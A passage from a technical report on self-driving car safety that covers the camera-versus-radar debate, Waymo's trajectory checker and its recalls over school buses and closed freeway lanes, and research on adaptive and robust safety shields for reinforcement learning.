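Lower speed is probably the most dependable of these remedies because it protects against any type of hidden object. It still requires a monitor that estimates how far the cameras can reliably see, not just whether they work. Slowing down is also dangerous if traffic behind is travelling fast in the same fog. A car that enters a dust cloud at 30 m/s has no time to slow down gently, so it would have to start slowing before it reached the cloud.

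### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

The remaining remedy is to give the car sensors that fail in different conditions. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, Waymo argues that cameras are not enough for driving without a human. Cameras detect signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures the three-dimensional shapes of objects, and radar tracks speeds and works through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. Radar would therefore be most useful in fog and dust, two of the three conditions that NHTSA is investigating, and it is unaffected by the third, glare.

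Musk has argued that adding radar makes a car less safe. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he wrote, "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise." He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's approach, replies that such radars are now common. It also reports that Tesla's engineers tried to talk Musk out of removing radar because rain or sun could blind the cameras.

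Musk's argument has some force because two sensors can disagree, and the software then needs a rule for when to brake. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one hazard in 1,000, each give one false alarm per 10,000 km, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, it misses one hazard in a million but brakes needlessly about twice as often as with one sensor. If it brakes only when both do, false alarms almost vanish, but it misses about two hazards in 1,000, twice as many as with the camera alone. False alarms are a real problem with ordinary car radar, which can mistake a bridge or a road sign for a stopped vehicle.

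The software can give radar little weight on a clear day and much more in fog, provided that the monitor detects the fog. Needless braking is a reason to combine the sensors carefully, but it does little to justify leaving out radar, the sensor that works best when the cameras fail.

More sensors do not help if the fault is in the software that processes their data. Uber's car in Tempe had radar and Cruise's robotaxi had lidar, but Uber's software misjudged where the pedestrian was going and Cruise's misjudged where she was. If the software merges all the sensor data into a single list of objects, and the policy and the shield both use that list, one merging error disables both. It would be better for the shield to receive data directly from at least one sensor, for example through a simple radar check that can brake the car regardless of what is on the list. Thick fog also limits lidar,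 because it scatters laser light.

Neither company's safety record settles the dispute. Waymo's cars also use detailed maps and drive only in areas the company has chosen, so their results do not isolate the effect of the sensors. Tesla says that FSD is far safer than human driving, but the Office of Senator Markey (2026) calls the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading. Even a reliable average over all driving would reveal little about safety in fog.

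Tesla may hold better evidence, because it has run its software both with and without radar. NHTSA has asked for any comparisons from before and after the switch to cameras alone, and for the distances at which the system detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It has also asked for the test records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek takes the title as a sign that Tesla knew cameras alone were less safe, but the document is not public, and the title by itself is weak evidence. The test records could show whether radar would have detected the vehicles that FSD missed, and how often radar would have caused unnecessary braking.

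## Waymo's trajectory checker, school buses and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have lidar and radar, which Tesla's lack, and a separate software layer that checks every path the learned driver proposes. Of the safeguards in the road cases so far, this layer is the most similar to the shields that researchers describe. Yet between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed recalls because its cars drove past stopped school buses, entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled them to. Waymo has reported no collisions in the school-bus or closed-lane cases. The path ahead was probably often clear, but the car was not allowed to take it.

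### How the learned driver and the checker fit together

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes driving software built around one large neural network, the Waymo Foundation Model. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data over time so that the car can react quickly. Another part is a vision-language model, which relates images to text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini. It is too slow to control the car but helps interpret rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, and the model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route even if the lanes are clear.

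Both parts feed a "World Decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, or planned paths, for the car. The full network is too large to run on board, so Waymo trains smaller networks to reproduce its behaviour and installs those.

Waymo describes its validation layer as a separate, AI-based system that checks every proposed trajectory against hard physical constraints and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". It is a post-shield because it acts after the policy has chosen a trajectory.

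Waymo's two posts give far less detail than the research papers on shields. They contain no shield model or proof, and they omit how often the checker rejects a trajectory and what the car does next. Waymo mentions reinforcement learning among the checker's techniques, so part of it is probably learned too. A learned checker may recognise dangers that no written rule covers, but it may also have unknown gaps.

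It is also unclear how independent the checker is. Waymo says the World Decoder produces both the trajectories and the signals used to validate them. It also says the network's explicit list of objects, their attributes and the layout of the lanes makes powerful safety checks possible while the car is driving. If the checker gets its information about the road only from this network, and the network misses a lane closure, the driver and the checker will make the same mistake. Waymo may have given the checker other inputs, but it hasn't described any.

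### A second driver instead of a checker

The chip maker NVIDIA supplies a different arrangement for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, whose driver has to supervise the system. NVIDIA said in January 2026 that a learned system does the core driving while a classical safety stack runs in parallel. In a classical stack, engineers divide driving into steps such as detection, prediction and planning, and write explicit rules for many of them. According to Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, an evaluator determines whether the learned system can handle a situation confidently, and the classical stack takes over if it cannot.

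A checker like Waymo's only assesses paths, but NVIDIA's second stack can also produce them, so the car has a complete alternative ready when the learned system can't handle a situation. Engineers can also read the classical rules and test them one by one. The evaluator is the weak point because it is a neural network, which can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

Neither arrangement is enough to keep a car out of a closed lane. A classical planner that treats traffic cones only as small obstacles could steer between two of them. Both stacks would then approve that path, unless one of them represents a line of cones as closing the lane.

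### School buses and the rule about not getting in the way

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and explained why the cars had done this in its filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

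Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This caused no known trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, when a car was waiting for a school bus, its software sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the road.

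The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo later identified the first known case as one on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. This was probably the same event as the Atlanta incident of that date, which led NHTSA to open an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it.

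Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The updated software no longer prioritizes keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The filing lists 12 police citations and no collisions. Waymo said the car's sensors and collision avoidance kept working normally while it passed a bus.

That gives real but limited protection. A bus hides the children who cross in front of it, and the Santa Monica collision showed that a fast reaction achieves little when a child appears a few metres away. The law protects those children even when nobody can see them, because it requires cars to stop before a child appears.

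This fault is a good argument for a simple, separate shield. The rule "stay stopped while the arm is out" is correct no matter how the software predicts other drivers' intentions. A checker that recognised the arm and enforced this rule would have kept the car stopped when the August release changed those predictions.

### More violations after the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of them came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about its software updates. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, since Waymo finished installing it on 17 November. A missing update cannot explain the violation on 1 December, which CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports.

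Topka, of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving in Austin while children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested, and whether it would file a recall. When Waymo announced the recall, it defended its overall record with pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a bus in Austin, apparently for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the event from video. The empty car was travelling in the opposite direction to the bus on an undivided road, and it was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote agent in Novi, Michigan. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past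 while the bus's stop arms were still out.

Five human drivers also passed that bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. The car's software made the cautious choice, but the agent who was supposed to resolve the uncertainty overruled it. The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. A checker could have kept the car in place if it had detected the stop arms itself and been able to reject the agent's answer. But if a detected stop arm always overrode the agent, a car could wait indefinitely behind a parked bus with a broken arm. A sensible compromise might be to ask a second agent when what the car detects conflicts with the first agent's answer.

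On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. The agency reports that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. It has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

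Most of the incidents happened after the fix, but that period was also longer. If the fault began in mid-September and all the incidents happened by the end of March, there were roughly 45 school days before the fix was complete and 75 after it. About 63% of the incidents would then fall in the later period if the fix had made no difference, and about 53% if it had reduced the daily rate by a third. The finding therefore shows that cars kept passing buses after the fix, but not that the fix had no effect.

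Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if someone records and reports it. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped buses in which the car drove on too early. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate that share.

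### Into the cones

Waymo's freeway recalls follow a similar pattern of fault, repair and recurrence. The table combines the company's filings with press accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car drives past ramp closure signs into a work zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
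| 19 May | Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving |
| 17 June | Waymo files a recall covering 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
| 29 June | All its driverless cars have the new software |
| Second week of November | Three cars enter a construction closure near Burlingame, and another appears to try to pass a police traffic break |
| 11 November | California's restriction on freeway driving takes effect |
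| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

In its first filing on the work zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the fault to the software giving too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Unlike the school-bus fault, this one did not come from a particular release, and the recall covers software going back to March 2022. The filing mentions no collisions or injuries.

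The phrase "and/or" joins two quite different faults. A simplified planner shows how either could send a car into the cones. Suppose the planner gives each path a penalty and takes the path with the lowest. Staying in the open lane has a penalty h for hazards such as a merging lorry. Entering the closed lane has a penalty pK, where p is the software's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed, and K is the penalty for driving in a closed lane. The car enters the closed lane if

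pK < h

Suppose h is 3 and K is 10. If a car puts the probability of a closure at only 20%, the expected penalty is 2, which is less than h, so the car enters the closed lane because it has failed to recognise the construction zone. At 90%, the expected penalty is 9, and the car stays out. But if K is only 2, a car enters even when it is certain that the lane is closed, because its priorities are wrong. An observer would see the same behaviour in both failures.

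This choice is also difficult at the start of a closure. Drivers are leaving the closed lane and merging into the others, so h is high, while the lane behind the cones may look empty. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the San Francisco area cars, recalled that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026).

Waymo's repair addressed both faults. According to the amended filing of 2 July, which NHTSA published, the new software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations, including by identifying planned closures better in advance and having remote workers give more help once a car is in a construction zone.

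The instruction to slow down helps even if the software's first judgment is wrong. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second needs about 75 m to stop from 29 m/s (65 mph) but about 14 m from 11 m/s (25 mph), so at the lower speed it is much more likely to stop in time if a road worker steps out from behind a lorry.

### California's restriction and two more recalls

Less than five months after Waymo returned to freeways, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. That same week, another car appeared to try to pass a California Highway Patrol traffic break, in which a patrol car holds back the traffic behind it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway driving was an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV barred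 Waymo from operating or testing on the state's freeways from 11 November.

The DMV stressed that the cars had entered construction zones repeatedly, even after earlier restrictions and the corrective action that followed the May incidents. The agency will keep the restriction in place until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

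Waymo announced the two new recalls on 20 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes and the other manual traffic control, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet, and describes the second fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Some earlier coverage gave 3,871, the figure from the June recall.

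Waymo called the recalls a standard part of its approach to safety. According to The Machine Record, an online register of such cases, the company said that the closed-lane fault arises only in unusual circumstances and that it knew of no related collisions or injuries. The register also cites a report that Waymo had already installed an update for the second fault. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes in the filing and reports that Waymo had no final remedy for the freeway fault in late November, so its cars were staying off freeways.

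The absence of collisions is not strong evidence that the behaviour was safe. A car can drive through many empty stretches of a closure before it meets a road worker. The 13 entries Waymo described in June happened on only three days, so they are a small sample of the conditions inside work zones.

### Clear paths that a car may not take

A car can satisfy a distance rule such as RSS at any speed in an empty closed lane, or on an empty ramp behind a closure sign, because there is nobody to keep a distance from. The rule doesn't cover whether the car may use that road, so the car has to learn this from signs, signals, people or an updated map.

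| Situation | What a check for obstacles finds | What the checker has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Cones close a lane | A gap between small objects, with free road behind | The cones form a line, and the line closes the lane |
| A sign closes a ramp | An empty ramp | The sign, or a record of the closure |
| A school bus stops | Room to pass | Its lights or stop arm, and whether the car's side of the road has to stop |
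| An officer directs traffic | A clear junction | Who is in charge, and which drivers a signal is for |
| Police hold back traffic | Free road beside and ahead of the patrol car | The patrol car is holding back every lane |

Shields can handle such rules with little change to their mathematics. A designer can mark "moving in a closed lane" as an unsafe state, like a collision, and the algorithm then finds how early the car has to slow down or change lanes. It is harder to supply the shield with reliable and timely information that the lane is closed.

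The checker also needs memory to track some of these facts. Suppose an officer raises a hand to stop a Waymo car, then lowers it and turns to wave pedestrians across. A checker that processed each camera image separately would detect no stop signal in the later images and would let the car go. The checker has to keep the order in force until the officer gives a new one. It also has to keep treating a school bus's red lights as on when a lorry briefly hides the bus.

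The checker needs an order of priority among its rules because absolute prohibitions would sometimes block the correct action. An officer may wave drivers through a red light or direct them into a lane closed by cones. A car that has already entered a work zone has to drive some distance inside it to get out, unless it stops and waits for help. The school-bus fault occurred because the software wrongly ranked keeping out of the way above the duty to stay stopped.

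This is harder when the car is unsure whether a lane is closed. In the simplified planner, a checker could overrule the trade-off and reject any path into a lane with more than, say, a 10% chance of being closed. The car with the 20% estimate would then stay out, whatever the penalty for the merging lorry. But with such a low threshold, a single cone that had fallen off a lorry might make every passing Waymo car treat the lane as closed. Waymo presents reading a police officer's hand signals at a crash scene as a task for its vision-language model, which is too slow for real-time control. The delay matters less when the car should stay where it is, provided that it waits by default until the model produces an answer.

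### The missing account of the checker

The published record does not show which component failed in any of these cases. Waymo's filings from December, June and July describe the behaviour of the driving system as a whole and do not mention the validation layer. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank in all three, although it gave reasons elsewhere in the text. Its posts about the layer do not give the date it was introduced, so outsiders cannot be sure that every car involved had it.

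If the checker was running, several explanations would fit the work-zone entries. The network might never have marked the lane as closed, so the checker had no reason to reject the trajectory. The checker might have had the information but no rule about closures, or a rule that ranked below avoiding another vehicle. It might even have rejected the learned driver's first trajectory, and the replacement led into the cones.

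In the first school-bus fault, the cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, so their software had evidently recognised a reason to wait. Waymo's explanation is that the software wrongly concluded the cars were in the way. A checker that enforced the bus law using correct information should have prevented the cars from moving off, so either the checker did not enforce that law in this situation, or its information about the lights and the stop arm was wrong.

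The repair depends on why the checker failed. It needs a separate source of information, such as its own cone detector, if it shared a perception error with the part of the system it checks, but better sensors would not help if it lacked a rule. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the failure mechanism behind the school-bus incidents and for video showing the car's planned paths. The most useful addition would be a record of the checker's inputs and decisions at each moment.

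### Repairing one scenario at a time

Waymo has made repairs after incidents, including those involving school buses and work zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a recall the company filed in May 2026 because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. A flooded lane and a coned-off lane look different, but in both cases the car has to determine that it cannot use the road ahead.

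There is a good case for fixing known faults quickly. Waymo finished updating its fleet for school buses less than three weeks after its committee approved the change, without having to bring cars into a workshop. A human driver who learns to stop for school buses can't pass that lesson on to thousands of others as quickly.

The same uniformity also spreads faults across the fleet. A change to the prediction software in August 2025 altered how thousands of cars behaved around school buses, though the engineers who made it may have been working on a different problem. Repairs can have similar side effects. To catch them, a developer has to rerun the tests for every earlier fault after each update, even one that seems unrelated.

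Because the cars run identical software, incidents also come in groups. If one car misreads a closure, the next to arrive will probably misread it too. Five cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. An operator can limit repeat incidents by closing that stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car enters it, much as Waymo's staff can now mark a region as having a blackout.

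A period without incidents after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 lane closures a week and wrongly enters one in 1,000, or one a week on average. A repair that prevents nine in ten entries would be a great improvement but would still leave an average of one every ten weeks. If the entries are independent, the chance of seeing none in the first eight weeks is about 45%, so the company could easily believe it had solved the problem.

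To be 95% confident that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 consecutive encounters with different closures without an entry. If 100 cars pass the same row of cones correctly, that is mainly evidence that the software can recognize that one row.

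## Adaptive shields with proofs: estimating unknown conditions while driving

Waymo's engineers fixed the school-bus and work-zone faults with software changes weeks after the first incidents. An adaptive shield changes its model or its limits while the car is driving, so it could respond to weak brakes or a slippery road within a single trip. The difficulty is keeping its proof of safety valid as it changes.

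*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves safety in advance for a range of conditions, which its shield then narrows using measurements. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates from samples how likely each outcome of an action is, and its shield assumes the worst probabilities that fit the data. Neither team has tried its method on a car. Feng and colleagues simulated trains, a walking robot and aircraft, while Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used small games and a data-streaming task.

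### A braking rule with an unknown in it

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and brakes without delay. If the designer knows only that it can brake at 3 m/s² or harder, the shield has to start braking 24 m before the obstacle. If measurements raise that lower bound to 5 m/s², 14.4 m is enough.

The main example in Feng and colleagues' paper is a train that has to stop before a fixed point on the track, but the reasoning is the same. Write D for the distance left, v for the speed and b for the braking the shield relies on. The shield keeps this condition true at all times:

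v² / 2b ≤ D

Before the vehicle sets off, the designer proves four statements for every value that b could take:

- The condition implies safety. A braking distance is never negative, so D is not negative either, and the car has not passed the obstacle.
- No permitted action breaks the condition. While the car brakes at b or harder, its braking distance shrinks at least as fast as the gap. The shield lets the car accelerate only if the condition would still hold one control cycle later.
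- A permitted action always exists, because the car can brake fully.
- Learning never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. A higher b shortens the braking distance, so a gap that was long enough stays long enough.

For a stationary obstacle, the check on acceleration is the RSS distance rule with the control cycle as the response time. With the half-second response time from the earlier RSS example, a car travelling at 12 m/s needs 34.4 m of clear road before it may speed up if b is 3 m/s², but only about 23 m if b is 5 m/s².

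Designers write these statements in differential dynamic logic, a language for proofs about systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The program KeYmaera X checks the proofs. The case studies required 32 proofs, and the program completed 27 of them alone or with a trivial hint. Feng and colleagues say an experienced user can finish each of the other five in under an hour.

Once the proofs are done, the vehicle only has to put the current value of b into a formula. This avoids the slow recomputation that Cano Córdoba's shields would need if the road iced over.

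### From measurements to a bound

Suppose the car takes n measurements of how hard it can brake. Each has a random error with standard deviation σ, and their average is m. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the shield can use the lower bound

b = m − zσ / √n

The factor z depends on the acceptable chance of a wrong bound. It is about 3.1 for a chance of one in 1,000 and 5.2 for one in 10 million. The table uses the stricter value, an average of 5.52 m/s² and an error of 1 m/s² per measurement.

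| Measurements | Lower bound from the data | Braking distance from 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 m/s² (the shield keeps 3 m/s²) | 24 m |
| 10 | 3.9 m/s² | 18.6 m |
| 100 | 5.0 m/s² | 14.4 m |
| 1,000 | 5.4 m/s² | 13.4 m |

A designer who accepted a one-in-1,000 chance of error could reach 5 m/s² with about 36 measurements. Making an error 10,000 times less likely therefore takes less than three times as many measurements.

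The measurements are harder to obtain. In one example, Feng and colleagues assume that a train's actual acceleration is a fixed multiple of the commanded acceleration plus a fixed offset, so gentle braking shows how well full braking would work. Tyres respond to gentle commands almost equally well on dry and wet roads but slip at very different limits, so gentle braking would not show how much grip a car has. The car would have to brake hard occasionally or estimate its grip in some other way.

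The choice of measurements can also invalidate the statistics. With the errors in the table, the highest of 100 readings is typically 2.5 m/s² too high, so keeping only the most favourable readings would give a dangerously optimistic estimate. Feng and colleagues let a learned program decide which measurements to average and how much risk of error to accept. The program can use the time and place of each measurement but not its value. The shield also never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle, because the vehicle's later position may depend on what it measured earlier.

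Averaging removes only independent errors. If a faulty sensor reads 1 m/s² too high every time, every bound in the table is 1 m/s² too high, however many measurements the car takes.

Some conditions vary along the route. In the train experiments, the unknown is how much the slope of the track helps or hinders the brakes at each point. The designer sets a limit k on how much this effect can change per metre. If the train took measurement ωᵢ at position xᵢ and is now at x, the upper bound on the slope's effect is

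Σ λᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + zσ√(Σ λᵢ²)

The weights λᵢ add up to 1. The first part is smallest when the nearest measurement gets all the weight, because older measurements become less informative with distance. The second part is smallest when all measurements are weighted equally. Using a few recent measurements therefore works better on irregular track with precise sensors, while averaging many works better on smooth track with noisy sensors.

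### Spending an error budget

Each update to a bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a budget, ε, for the total chance of error over the whole run, and each update uses up part of it. When the budget runs out, the shield stops updating but keeps its current bounds. The chance that any bound is ever wrong is therefore at most ε, which let Feng and colleagues prove that the system stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that the real environment fits the model. The fixed probabilistic shields described at the start give no such guarantee for the whole run.

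In most of the experiments, the allowed probability of a wrong bound was one in 10 million per episode, which adds up to at most one in 1,000 over 10,000 episodes. At that rate, a fleet making a million trips a week would have a wrong bound at most once every ten weeks on average, and many wrong bounds would do no harm.

The aircraft experiment applied the budget to a yes-or-no question. An approaching aircraft either followed the rules for avoiding collisions or might do anything its engines allowed. Two signals could indicate that it followed the rules: a radio call and an analysis of its path. Each had a one-in-10,000 chance of wrongly clearing an aircraft that did not, which was 1,000 times the budget. Together they had a one-in-100-million chance of being wrong, which was within the budget, so the shielded aircraft could make a gentler manoeuvre when both were present. This calculation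 requires the two signals to fail independently, which is hard to establish for sensors on a car, as the section on degraded cameras showed.

### Results in simulation

Feng and colleagues compared policies trained with no shield, a fixed shield and an adaptive shield. The scores are averages over three training runs, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Score, no shield | Score, fixed shield | Score, adaptive shield |
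|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly line | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensors | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on smooth tracks, noisy sensors | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

No policy with a shield crashed during or after training. The policies with a fixed shield also received the estimates, so the difference between the last two columns comes from what the shield allowed.

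The train on the hilly line shows why the fixed shield did poorly. The brakes gave 4 m/s², but in the model a slope could take away 3 m/s² of that, so the fixed shield had to assume only 1 m/s². Stopping from 30 m/s would then take 450 m, compared with about 113 m on level track. The robot was worse off because it did not know where the bridge was, and the fixed shield never let it cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it detected the bridge.

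Too large an error budget removes the shield's protection. With a budget of one in ten per episode, the train on smooth tracks crashed 124 times on average during training, at least as often as with no shield. With one in 1,000 it crashed once in three training runs, and with one in 100,000 or less it never crashed. On the hilly line, a cruder statistical formula for the bounds kept the train safe but gave a score of 5.4, no better than the fixed shield.

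The simulators followed the shield models by design, so the absence of crashes mainly confirms that the software meets the proof's conditions. It is not evidence that the model of slopes and brakes fits any real railway, let alone a road.

### Assuming the worst odds that fit the data

Braking strength is a single number, but other irregular events, such as a wheel slipping or a pedestrian stepping out, happen by chance. A Markov decision process describes them by giving the probability of each possible next state after each action. The fixed probabilistic shields described earlier need exact values for those probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use a robust Markov decision process, which gives a range for each probability.

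They obtain the ranges by trying every action in every state many times in a simulator and counting the outcomes. If an outcome never occurs in n tries, the highest probability the shield still has to allow for is

1 − (τ/2)^(1/n)

where τ is the accepted chance that this particular range is wrong. The overall chance of error has to cover every range in the model. With 1,000 ranges and 5% overall, τ is 0.005%. The table applies this to a skid that never happened in the samples.

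| Tries without a skid | Point estimate | Probability the shield allows for |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 41% |
| 100 | 0 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A shield built on point estimates would assign the skid zero probability in every row. If the true probability is 5%, 20 tries will include no skid 36% of the time, so this mistake would be common.

From the ranges, the shield works out β(s), an upper limit on the risk from state s if the car drives as safely as possible and the probabilities are as bad as the data allow. In a state that breaks the safety rule, β(s) is 1. In any other state,

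β(s) = min over actions a of [ max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) β(s′) ]

P(s, a) contains every set of probabilities μ that fits the ranges for action a. For each action, the shield uses the μ that gives the highest average future risk, then takes the action for which this worst-case risk is lowest.

Suppose a car can hold its speed or brake. Either action may lead to a close call, and half of all close calls end in a collision however well the car drives. If there is no close call, the road ahead is clear and the risk is zero. According to the data, the chance of a close call is 2% to 8% if the car holds its speed and 1% to 3% if it brakes. The worst-case risks are therefore 4% and 1.5%, so β is 1.5%. If the limit is 3%, the car may not simply hold its speed. A shield that used a point estimate of 5% for the chance of a close call at constant speed would calculate a risk of 2.5% and let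 the car hold its speed.

### A risk allowance that the shield carries forward

The shield also tracks how much risk the policy may still take. Before each action, the policy divides its remaining allowance y among the possible next states. It must give each state s′ an allowance v(s′) of at least β(s′), and the worst-case average of these allowances may not exceed y. In the example, braking uses up to 1.5 of the 3 percentage points to cover a close call. If the road turns out to be clear, the car can keep about 1.5% for later.

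This avoids Heck and colleagues' two-branch dilemma because the policy has to commit in advance to an allowance for each branch. It can give one branch an allowance of 1 and the other 0, and the shield then blocks the bad action in the second branch.

The shield limits the probabilities with which a policy picks its actions. In the braking example, it would accept a policy that held its speed in 60% of cases and braked in the rest, if that policy kept no allowance for a clear road. The average risk would then be exactly 3%. After a crash, a company might find it hard to explain that the shield had let its car choose the riskier action at random.

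Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy the shield accepts keeps its total risk within the limit. In their experiments, the ranges were right with at least 95% confidence. In one version of Pac-Man, the limit on the risk of being caught by a ghost was 5%. Because the data behind the ranges could also be misleading, the overall guaranteed limit is just under 10%. A road vehicle would need a far lower risk limit and a far smaller chance of misleading data.

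The team compared its shield with one built on point estimates in six tasks, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. The point-estimate shield often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when it had few or a moderate number of samples. The robust shield stayed within the limit and earned less at first, but its rewards later approached those of a shield that knew the true probabilities. In a version of Pac-Man where the player sometimes slipped, the smallest samples left the probability ranges so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The safety test was fairly coarse because each measurement used 15 episodes. A policy that was safe only 90% of the time would pass all 15 about once in five attempts.

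### Where the data would come from

Researchers can return a simulator to any state as often as they like. Cano Córdoba's model of two crossing cars had about 1.1 million states and three actions, so trying each action 100 times in each state would take about 330 million samples. Nobody could collect those samples on a road, because many of the states occur moments before a collision.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses only existing records, which for a car would be its driving logs. Its shield also assumes the worst probabilities that fit the data, with 90% confidence, but it judges each action's future risk without counting risks already taken. Each of four benchmarks was run 1,000 times, and the shield helped most when data were scarce. In a maze with two ghosts, the worst 1% of runs with the shield scored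 better than the average run without it. On a frozen lake with hidden holes, policies learned from few records stayed out of the holes but did not reach the goal, just as a car that refused to move whenever it had too little logged data would be safe but useless.

Another option is to collect data while the policy is learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes. The paper reports that a cautious shield can block actions because there is little data on them, which prevents it from collecting the data that would show they are safe. In a test with two aircraft, the most cautious shields did not produce the safest policies, because they kept the agent on an imperfect route that it had tried often. More frequent updates also made the final policy less safe in this test. It was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes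 with an update every 250 episodes, and in 7.0% with one every 2,000.

To address this, the researchers let the agent bypass the shield in 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a public road it would turn off the shield in situations where the car has the least information.

### When learning makes the car less safe

The braking proof assumes that the unknown value stays constant while the shield relies on it. Suppose the car has raised its bound to 5 m/s² on dry tarmac and then reaches a patch that has less grip and an obstacle on it. The table compares this car with one that still assumes 3 m/s², if each shield intervenes at the last moment its bound permits.

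| Braking on the patch | Distance needed from 12 m/s | Shield that assumes 3 m/s² (brakes at 24 m) | Shield that has learned 5 m/s² (brakes at 14.4 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 14.4 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 4 m/s² | 18 m | Stops in time | Hits the obstacle at 5.4 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 36 m | Hits it at 6.9 m/s | Hits it at 9.3 m/s |

Ice that allows braking of only 2 m/s² lies outside the designer's range, so neither shield has a valid guarantee. The middle row is more troubling because braking of 4 m/s² was within the range from the start, and a car that had not adapted would have stopped. The adaptive car crashes because it relies on an estimate that was correct a moment earlier but no longer is.

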